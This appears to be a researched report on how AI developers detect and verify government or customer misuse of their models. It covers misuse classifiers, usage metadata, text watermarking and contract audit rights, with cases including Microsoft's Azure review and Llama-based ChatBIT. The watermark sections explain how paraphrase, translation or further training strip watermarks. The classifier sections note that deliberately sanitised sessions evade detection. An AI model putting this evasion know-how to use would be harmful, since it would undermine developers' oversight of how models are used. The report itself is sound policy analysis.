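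This is strong evidence of what the subscriber was building, and the removal of the warrant check makes the purpose fairly clear. But the finished platform runs on the customer's premises with local models, so Anthropic's logs don't show whose dossiers the service has requested, and banning the subscriber did not disable the platform.

These cases show what a developer can learn after it notices suspicious activity, but not how often it notices. Developers choose which investigations to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse. Most of the cases also involve people who used false identities or evaded regional bans, and a developer can ban such users without much argument. An agency with a signed contract would probably dispute the findings, so the developer would need firmer evidence.

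### False alarms

Misuse is rare in most logs, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the developer runs a classifier on the agency's 1,000,000 sessions that catches 95% of forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones. It flags 190 of the 200 forbidden sessions and 4,999 of the 999,800 permitted ones, so only 3.7% of its flags are correct.

The developer can have people read all 5,189 flagged sessions, which would take about 865 hours at ten minutes each. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the real breaches and mistake 2% of the permitted sessions for breaches, they will find 171 real breaches and make 100 false accusations.

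A second classifier can reduce both the work and the errors. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real breaches that reach it and only 5% of the false flags:

| Stage | Forbidden sessions left | Permitted sessions left | Share that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| First classifier | 190 | 4,999 | 3.7% |
| Second classifier | 171 | 250 | 41% |
| Human review | 154 | 5 | 97% |

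The reviewers now have 421 sessions to read, which takes about 70 hours. But each stage discards some real breaches, and in total the developer misses 46 of the 200.

The table's figures depend on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first. If phone records trigger both, the second might keep half of the false flags instead of 5%. The reviewers would then receive about 2,500 permitted sessions along with the 171 forbidden ones, and only 6% of the flags would be correct. Human reviewers could make the same mistakes, so asking the agency for the warrant may be the most useful second test.

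Real classifiers can also be much worse than the one in this example. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, and compared its average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged that group. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement). But the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unconstrained role-play. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. Both forbidden tracking and much of the agency's lawful work involve such details, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% may be optimistic.

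Grouping flags by user can help a great deal. Suppose the agency has 1,000 analysts with 1,000 sessions each, and five of them ran all 200 forbidden sessions, 40 each. The first classifier would raise about five false flags for a typical analyst but about 43 flags for each of those five analysts. If false flags were random, a threshold of 20 flags would pick out those five and almost certainly nobody else.

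In practice, some analysts draw more false flags than others. An analyst who spends all day on lawful phone-record cases could collect more flags than any of the five. Grouping also fails if the agency sends every request through one shared account without identifying the analyst, or if 200 analysts each break the rule once.

### What the text can't settle

Some users state their purpose. Accounts that Anthropic linked to a local state security bureau in China told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state and had it write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. A reviewer would need little information beyond these conversations to recognise this as surveillance.

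In other cases, the purpose doesn't appear in the conversation at all. Anthropic found a company using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges.

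Biology is hard for another reason. The same research can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. After reviewing several such cases, Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work like this. It argued that developers also need to know who the user is and which institution they work for. That would help less with the agency, because the developer already knows its identity.

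Developers can also learn little from stored text about what users did with an answer, unless the users come back to the model or publish the answer. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop a guided rocket returned to it within hours of an apparently failed test to find out what had gone wrong. In another case, investigators matched text that Claude had written with a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. But an analyst's summary of phone records will probably never appear in public, and the analyst may have no reason to mention it to the model again.

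Even the user's identity can be uncertain. One hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and blended this traffic with the owners' traffic. If a developer found forbidden sessions under the agency's key, the agency could claim that somebody had stolen the key. The developer would need the agency's login records to check that claim.

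Users may spread their work across several accounts or several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so one developer's logs may contain only part of it.

Investigators can sometimes work out how a model was used even when the text of the conversations is missing. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude and used a service with zero data retention to hide what the researchers wrote. But the platform's developers had built it using other Claude accounts, and in those conversations they referred to the researchers as customers. The agency could reveal itself in the same way if its programmers used an ordinary account to build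 a tracking tool.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. If the agency's 200 breaches were careless and varied, a classifier that catches 95% of such cases would almost certainly flag some of them. But if all the analysts had learned to leave out names and reasons, the classifier could miss all 200 for the same reason. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against frequent, careless violations but much weaker evidence against deliberate ones.

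## What can be learned without reading the conversations?

A company that never sees what a customer typed still knows what it sold, to whom, when and how much. Outsiders may know more, because employees talk to journalists and researchers publish what they have built. The most detailed public case is Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli Ministry of Defense in 2025. The ministry bought storage and AI services on Azure, including OpenAI's models. Microsoft hosted the models, and OpenAI told reporters only that it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

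### Leaked sales records

In January 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on leaked commercial records from Israel's defense ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that translation made up about half of the military's use of Azure's AI services in the first year of the war in Gaza, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. The military's monthly use of these services rose sevenfold in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war began. By March 2024 it was 64 times the pre-war level.

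About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems. The journalists took this as a sign of combat or intelligence work, because an army has less reason to isolate systems used for administrative work such as payroll. But the records didn't show how any unit used the tools.

The Associated Press then obtained internal Microsoft data and calculated a much larger increase. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) put the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 at nearly 200 times its level before the attack. Both counts show a steep rise, but they started from different periods and may have covered different products, so neither multiple means much without its baseline.

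The data also showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but the reporters relied on an Israeli intelligence officer to learn what was being transcribed. The officer said the military used Azure to process phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance.

### Microsoft's first review

In May 2025, Microsoft published the result of an internal review, supplemented by an outside firm's fact-finding (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

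The review had two large gaps, which Microsoft acknowledged. The company could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or how the ministry used its government cloud, which other companies supplied. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report. Microsoft also didn't answer when asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

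Interviews are weak evidence of innocence if the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that this happened in the first review. Some engineers apparently knew that the ministry's data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel seemed to understand its military purpose, but none of this came out in that review.

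### The Unit 8200 archive

On 6 August 2025 the same three outlets alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes several sources who described the project's ambition as storing "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

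The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

They equated the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, or 57 megabytes an hour. Mobile networks can compress speech to about a tenth of that size, so the same space could hold some 2 billion hours of calls. It could also hold about 11 million hours of video at one gigabyte an hour. An archive's contents can't be identified from its size, and here the sources supplied that information.

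Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

### The second review

Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft confirmed that its standard terms forbade the alleged use.

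Six weeks later, Microsoft's president announced the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He said the investigators had read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the ministry's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

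Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the subscriptions belonged to one unit, which he didn't name. Microsoft's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The summary doesn't say whether the ministry offered any evidence.

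Press coverage made the finding sound more certain than it was. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report, stated that the review had found that Microsoft's products helped carry out mass surveillance. Smith had said only that there was evidence for parts of the reporting. Microsoft has never said publicly that the Dutch servers held intercepted calls, or that anyone used them to choose a bombing target. Covington finished its work after September 2025 without changing its factual findings.

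Microsoft acted without proving either point. A supplier that suspects a breach can stop selling if its contract allows, and leave the customer to dispute the decision. Accusing a government of a crime would take much stronger evidence than storage figures and emails.

The cut may have had little practical effect. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that it would not damage the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Unit 8200 reportedly moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, and The Guardian's sources said that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If the data has left Azure, Microsoft can no longer read it, even if it changes its mind about doing so.

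### Privacy and its critics

Microsoft left the files unread because customers must be able to trust it with their data. A hospital or bank might well hesitate to store records with a company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. Smith called privacy a fundamental right and also pointed to its business value.

That principle limited what Microsoft could learn, as Smith partly acknowledged. He thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. So Microsoft relied on people outside the company to describe material on its own servers. It is unclear whether its staff could have read the files at all, since cloud customers can encrypt data with keys that the host doesn't hold.

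The policy also protected the customer's privacy in a way that may have harmed the people whose calls the customer had allegedly recorded. +972 Magazine reported that documents summarising a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the head of Unit 8200 did not mention Palestinians.

Human rights groups welcomed the September decision as a first step. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter urging Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. In May 2026, five groups complained that Microsoft had published neither its findings nor a list of the services it had suspended (Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*). The June summary didn't include that list either.

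Employees were harsher. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after he helped organise a vigil for Palestinians, called the September decision a significant win but said it affected "only a small subset of services". HG (2026) reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* that Nasr's group, No Azure for Apartheid, called the investigation a sham when Microsoft closed it.

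The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The official summary doesn't mention the departure.

In that summary, Microsoft promised five changes, none of which involves reading customers' content: stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances abroad, periodic reviews of its policies, better guidance for staff, and another way for them to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. The clearance review could matter for verification, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

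### What metadata can settle

Metadata is useful for catching false denials. If a customer claims not to use a service, a large bill for it makes the claim hard to believe. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's evidence that Israel's defense ministry used Microsoft storage in the Netherlands.

The volume of use can reveal a large programme but not a small one. In the invented agency, the 200 forbidden sessions use about 1 million tokens of the quarter's 5 billion. If the agency's total use normally varies by 5% from one quarter to the next, that variation is 250 times as large as the forbidden use, so nobody could find those sessions from the agency's total bill. But if a customer stored an archive of a whole population's calls, the host would notice, because the archive would take up thousands of terabytes.

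Timing can link use to an event. The jump in October 2023 coincided with the start of the war and was almost certainly related to it. But a war also increases an army's need for translation, logistics, medical records and defence against hackers. If the agency's use doubled in the week of a demonstration, its analysts might have been identifying protesters or answering complaints about road closures. Per-user records would narrow this down by showing whether the increase came from the intelligence desk or the press office.

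The choice of product narrows the possibilities further. Speech-to-text implies recordings, and heavy translation implies material in a language that the customer's staff can't easily read. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could guess the project's purpose just from knowing that an intelligence unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. That is a reasonable inference, but the same facts would also fit lawful interception of specific suspects. The dispute was over whose calls the unit had recorded, which invoices don't show.

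The location of stored data matters mainly because it determines which laws apply. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might force cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad if somebody suspected it had been used in human rights violations. Servers in the Netherlands therefore gave Dutch and European authorities a possible way to obtain evidence that Microsoft itself would not examine.

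A developer that sells through a cloud company may have much less evidence than Microsoft, which had subscription records for individual military units and its own staff's emails about them. Even if the developer had a breakdown of sales by customer, it could do little more with it than decide which customer to question.

### Watermarks

Text that a customer shares can sometimes be traced through a watermark, a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's word choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model writes each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice because a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways.

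Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. Ordinary text of *T* tokens should then contain about *T*/2 green ones, and the detector measures how far the actual count *G* departs from that:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A higher *z* means chance is a less likely explanation. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a 200-token passage will contain about 140 green tokens, which gives a *z* of 5.7. Text without the watermark would reach that count about once in 130 million passages. A 20-token passage with the same share has only 14 green tokens, and text without the watermark has at least that many about 6% of the time. A detector therefore needs at least a few paragraphs to be reliable.

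A watermark also needs text that the model could have worded differently. When the model copies a list of phone numbers from a database, there is no wording for the software to adjust. An analyst's summary of phone records might include many such passages, which would weaken the watermark.

Rewriting the text destroys the pattern. Replacing a word may change that token from green to red, and it also changes the list for the next token. If a thorough paraphrase lowers the green share of the 200 tokens to 55%, *z* falls to 1.4, a score that ordinary text reaches about one time in eleven. Translating the text into another language normally removes this kind of watermark, because none of the original tokens remain.

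Google DeepMind has used a different text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no drop in users' ratings (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024). A watermark like this shows that a particular company's model probably wrote a passage, but not which customer asked for it, because every customer's text carries the same pattern.

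A developer could instead give each customer a separate key. Suppose that a year after the developer deleted its logs, a whistleblower sends a newspaper the agency's dossier on one of the paper's reporters. The developer could test the dossier against the agency's key and show that its model probably wrote the text for that account. This would work even under zero data retention, because the developer needs to keep only the key. For the 200-token passage, trying the keys of 10,000 customers would raise the risk of a false match from 1 in 130 million to about 1 in 13,000, which is still low.

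Someone first has to obtain the dossier, though, and most of the agency's summaries will never leave its offices. Whoever hosts the model must also run the watermarking software. A customer that runs the model on its own computers could switch the software off unless the developer could prevent it.

### Open weights and published papers

A developer that releases a model's weights usually has to rely on public sources to learn how the model was used, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama, its family of open models. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, reported for Reuters on a paper published that June. Its six authors came from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to make ChatBIT,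 a tool for military questions and intelligence work.

Meta, whose licence banned military use, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. The breach was unusually easy to establish because the researchers had named the model they started from and described ChatBIT's purpose in their paper. ChatBIT's practical importance remained in doubt, because they had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues and didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

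If ChatBIT's makers had not published, Meta would probably have had no evidence that they had used its model. A watermark would not have helped much, since anyone running an open model can delete the software that adds it. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained watermarks into the weights, but found that they are removed by further training on ordinary text, and ChatBIT's makers had also trained their model further.

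Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. It extended the permission to several allied governments in 2025. A reviewer who finds Llama in a military system now also has to establish which country's military is using it to tell whether the use was allowed.

In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen of the Chinese military's procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's licence doesn't ban military use, so the notices aren't evidence of a breach. But they suggest that researchers can still find military uses through public documents, at least while the military has to advertise for suppliers.

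### Who noticed first

| Case | Could the developer read the content? | Who noticed first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Yes | Anthropic | Sustained suspicious activity |
| Distillation of Claude | Yes | Anthropic | Repetitive traffic from linked accounts |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Yes, while the subscriber was building it | Anthropic | Conversations about the design |
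| Israeli military's use of Azure | No | Journalists | Leaked documents and insiders |
| ChatBIT | No | Outside researchers and journalists | A published paper |

Developers who held the conversations noticed how their models had been used before outsiders did, but otherwise outsiders noticed first. For example, newspapers broke the news that the US military had used Claude on a system that Anthropic could not observe, during its operation in Venezuela.

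The table covers only cases that somebody made public. A small, disciplined customer that runs its own model, publishes nothing and has no unhappy employees would not appear in it.

Outside discovery can also come very late. Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, about three years before the August 2025 article. A developer that kept logs of a similar programme for the usual 30 days would have deleted all but the last month's records by the time the article appeared.

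## What audit rights do contracts give, and have they worked?

A customer accused in the press of breaking an AI developer's rules may not have to tell the developer what happened unless their contract requires it. An audit right is a contract term that lets one party inspect the other's records, systems or premises. Software companies and arms exporters have long used audit rights, but AI developers' standard contracts contain weaker ones. Older cases suggest that even a strong right is of little use if a government refuses the inspection or never kept the records.

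### What an audit clause has to settle

An audit clause has to settle at least seven things:

- the trigger: whether the supplier can inspect at any time or needs a reason, such as a credible allegation
- the notice: how long the customer has before the inspection starts
- the records: whether the inspector sees only metadata or also conversations, tool actions and the customer's case files
- the inspector: the supplier's staff, an independent auditor or a government official
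- secrecy: what the inspector may tell the supplier
- the cost: who pays, and whether that changes if the inspector finds a breach
- the remedy: what the supplier can do about a breach or a refusal to cooperate

Microsoft's standard agreement for volume licences lets it check a customer's compliance on 30 days' notice, using an independent auditor bound to confidentiality. Microsoft pays for the audit unless 5% or more of the customer's use is unlicensed. In that case the customer pays, and must also buy the missing licences at 125% of the list price.

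Thirty days' notice suits an audit that counts copies of a word processor, where it doesn't matter what anyone wrote. It would work badly for the invented agency. If the agency keeps conversations for 30 days, every conversation from before the notice will have expired by the time the audit starts. To prevent this, the clause would have to require the agency to stop deleting conversations on the day it receives the notice.

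What triggers an inspection affects how much the inspector has to read. Suppose the clause allows a routine inspection of 1,000 sessions chosen at random from the agency's 1,000,000, of which 200 are forbidden. The sample has only an 18% chance of containing at least one forbidden session. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need about 14,900 sessions, which would take nearly 2,500 hours to read at ten minutes each. An inspector who already has a reporter's name and a month can search the log for both in an afternoon. Routine inspections are still useful for checking that the agency keeps logs at all.

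Secrecy is probably the hardest term to negotiate. An agency won't let a developer's staff look through its investigations, but it might accept an inspector with a security clearance who reads the sessions and the warrants and tells the developer only whether the agency broke the rules. The developer would depend entirely on the inspector's judgement, so it matters who chooses and pays the inspector.

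### What developers' standard terms allow

Among the main AI developers, Anthropic has had standard terms that come fairly close to an audit right. Its 2025 commercial terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify how they used the service. Anthropic could have asked the agency for the warrant behind a suspicious session. But it had no right to enter the agency's offices or search its systems, and it would have had little besides its own logs to help it detect a false answer.

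OpenAI's business terms from the same period relied mainly on suspending or ending the service. Google Cloud's terms gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before Google could suspend the service. A host can use those powers once it has evidence of a breach, but they don't help it get that evidence. Meta could end a user's licence for its Llama models after a breach, and the user then had to delete the model, but the licence didn't provide for an inspection to confirm the deletion.

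Customers often have stronger rights to inspect developers than developers have to inspect them. When a developer handles personal data on a European customer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor it appoints. Developers usually offer an outside firm's security report first. So the agency could check how the developer stored its phone records, but the developer had no equivalent right to check what the agency did with them.

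US defence contracts also tend to give audit rights to the government. For large prototype agreements, federal law generally requires a clause that lets the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examine the companies' records. A company that wants to inspect the military has to negotiate that right.

### The Pentagon contract papers

It was hard to tell whether any AI developer had negotiated such a right until September 2026, when The Intercept, a US news outlet, reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers. It obtained them through a freedom-of-information suit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which published them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million,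 and later amendments to them. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that allows the companies to receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Department's plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies give briefings on how their models perform, comment on the Department's AI strategy, forecast risks and take part in simulated exercises.

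A company could learn a good deal from this exchange. For example, if a test dataset consisted of transcribed phone calls, the company could infer that the Department wanted help with phone calls. But these materials are meant for building and improving tools. A test dataset doesn't show what analysts actually typed, and a briefing contains only what the Department chooses to include. As Biddle describes it, the provision gives companies no right to demand logs of actual use.

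The government fully redacted the most relevant part of the papers, a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's 27 February 2026 amendment covering classified networks. The section could contain an audit right, a promise to keep logs, or only a description of the government's own supervision. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

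None of the papers released for Google or xAI has an oversight section. That is weak evidence that the companies' agreements lack one, because as of September, the government had not released their agreements for classified networks.

Another of the OpenAI documents may not be the signed contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version labelled P00003, which calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the Department signed a separate form that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. OpenAI said the released text was an earlier draft and that the Department had removed the phrase about refusal rates at the company's request.

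The government changed its account of the document. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after several days said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

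Both parties now deny that the contract contains the disputed wording, and a clerk could easily have released the wrong file. But The Intercept can't confirm this without the signed text. The February amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed section, but the government redacted its contents too.

OpenAI has published some of its contract's language on surveillance, but outsiders can't judge an audit right from excerpts that one party selected. After the Department announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks in May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that the Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

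### The Navy's missing software records

An earlier dispute with the US military shows what can happen when a supplier relies on the customer to track its own use. Bitmanagement, a small German company, made software for viewing 3D scenes. The US Navy bought licences through a reseller, so Bitmanagement had no direct contract with the Navy.

Bitmanagement's software originally had a lock that tied each copy to one computer. In 2013 the Navy wanted to install the software across its network. Bitmanagement agreed to remove the lock because the Navy was going to use a separate program, made by Flexera, to limit how many people could use the software at once. The Navy then copied the software onto at least 429,604 computers without using Flexera's program as agreed, so there was no reliable limit or count.

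Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and asked for nearly $600 million. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Navy had an implied licence to make the copies, but only on condition that it tracked use with Flexera. The Navy had not done so, and the copies therefore infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

In 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, a tiny fraction of the claim and about 36 cents a copy. The appeals court upheld that sum in January 2025. The judges estimated what price the two sides would have agreed on in a fair negotiation, based on estimated use rather than the number of installations. The software was never opened on most of the computers where it was installed.

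The holding is useful to an AI developer because Bitmanagement won by showing that the Navy had failed to track use of its software, without proving what any sailor had done with it. A developer could likewise make complete logs a condition of its licence, so that missing logs alone would put the agency in breach. But the damages were discouraging, and the case took almost nine years. Bitmanagement had also given up a technical control in exchange for the Navy's promise, and a developer makes a similar trade when it gives a customer a model to run.

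### Spyware makers and their customers' logs

Companies that sell spyware to governments face nearly the same problem as AI developers. Spyware contracts limit whom a customer may target, but the customer chooses the targets and keeps the resulting data secret.

Paragon, an Israeli company, sold its Graphite spyware to Italy's intelligence agencies on terms that forbade targeting journalists. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, including Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage. That June, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz it had offered Italy's government and parliament a way to determine whether its system had been used against him. Paragon said that the authorities declined and that it ended the contracts.

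The Italian side disputed how the contracts had ended, describing the decision as mutual. Its intelligence department reportedly objected that Paragon's check would expose secret work. That objection is reasonable, because a spyware system's records would reveal every other target to a foreign company. If an audit clause doesn't settle in advance how secret information will be handled, the customer has a defensible reason to refuse the audit.

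Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee did examine the agencies' records. It reported in June 2025 that the agencies had lawfully used Graphite on two activists who helped migrants at sea, but that it had found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. A week later, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. They could identify the spyware from the traces, but not the government behind it. Paragon had lost a customer over its offer, and it was still unclear who had targeted the journalists.

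NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, has claimed a stronger right. In 2021 it said it could not see its customers' data but that customers were "obligated to provide us with such information under investigations". Customers that refused risked losing the service.

That right, or something like it, seems to have worked in one case. In August 2020 NSO began to suspect that a customer had used Pegasus on the phones of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers in London. An NSO manager called Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised the company, and she warned one of the lawyers. A Citizen Lab researcher independently raised the alarm the same day. An English judge later found that agents of Dubai or the United Arab Emirates had probably carried out the hacking with the ruler's authority. The princess's lawyers told the court that NSO had ended the customer's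 contract.

In other cases, NSO's checks cleared customers, but outside evidence later suggested the checks were wrong. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, NSO said it had investigated and nobody had used its technology on him or the relatives reporters asked about. In 2021, Amnesty International's technical team found traces of Pegasus on the phone of his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, dating from a few days after the murder. NSO disputed the finding. If Amnesty was right, either a customer gave NSO incomplete records or NSO's search was too narrow. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because NSO published neither the logs nor its method.

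Court papers from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, unsealed in 2024, showed that NSO had disconnected ten government customers for abuse. So a supplier can sometimes inspect governments and cut them off. But NSO decided when to investigate and what to announce, and it had a conflict of interest, which AI developers share, because it earned money from the customers it was investigating.

### Inspecting weapons after export

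The US government, which has much more bargaining power than any software company, requires weapons buyers to accept later inspections as a term of the sale. Under the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme, officials visit storage sites and check the serial numbers of sensitive items, such as portable missiles and night-vision devices, against their own lists.

Even these inventories fall behind in a war. In January 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the United States had sent Ukraine $1.7 billion of sensitive equipment that needed inventories, and that inventories for about $1 billion of it (59%) were overdue as of June 2023. The Department could not confirm where all of the equipment was, though an overdue inventory doesn't mean that anyone stole or misused it.

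Serial numbers also can't show what a buyer did with a weapon. Between 2015 and 2021, the US Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose airstrikes during the war in Yemen killed many civilians. In June 2022 the GAO reported that the Defense Department had recorded no investigation of possible unauthorised use, and that the State Department could provide no evidence of one either.

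Guatemalan security forces publicly misused jeeps that the United States had given them to fight drug trafficking and smuggling. In August 2018 they drove the jeeps past the US embassy and surrounded the offices of a United Nations-backed anti-corruption commission. The GAO later found that the Defense Department had never evaluated whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose.

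An AI audit could in principle reveal more about use than a weapons inspection, because a conversation log records the use itself, whereas a stored missile doesn't show why someone might fire it. But outsiders can't observe an analyst's session with a model as they might a missile launch, so the developer depends far more on the log than a weapons inspector depends on an inspection.

### Why a remedy may come too late

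A developer that has an audit right, inspects the agency and proves a breach still needs a remedy. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, who directs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, argues that US defence contracts give developers very little recourse.

Under an ordinary federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act lets a company bring a claim against the government. The company usually has to keep working while the claim proceeds, and if it wins, it usually receives money. The Act doesn't cover other-transaction agreements, a flexible kind of contract that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. The parties to these agreements can include a similar procedure but don't have to, so a developer that didn't negotiate a remedy may not have one.

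The 2025 AI deals are of this kind. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype other-transaction agreement. When Tillipman wrote in March 2026, OpenAI had not said what sort of contract covered its classified work. The papers released in September suggest that it was also an other-transaction agreement, because they present the work as an amendment to the 2025 prototype deal. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists that deal as an other-transaction agreement running to June 2027.

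Selling through an integrator can also limit a developer's audit rights. Claude, for example, reached the military's classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the contractor Palantir. Tillipman notes that in such cases the developer's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model, since some of the terms may be in a private contract between the developer and the integrator. If the agency bought its model this way, the developer could demand records from the contractor, but the contractor might have no right to demand them from the agency. To get the agency's records, the developer needs the audit right to appear in every contract along the chain.

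A US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. According to Biddle, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike.

Tillipman also objects that a dispute over a use ends months or years after the use, and in the meantime the government acts on its own reading of the law. Bitmanagement's case took even longer. Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Bitmanagement had at least lost licence fees, but if the agency tracks a reporter, the developer loses almost nothing that a court could measure. The reporter suffers the harm and isn't a party to the contract.

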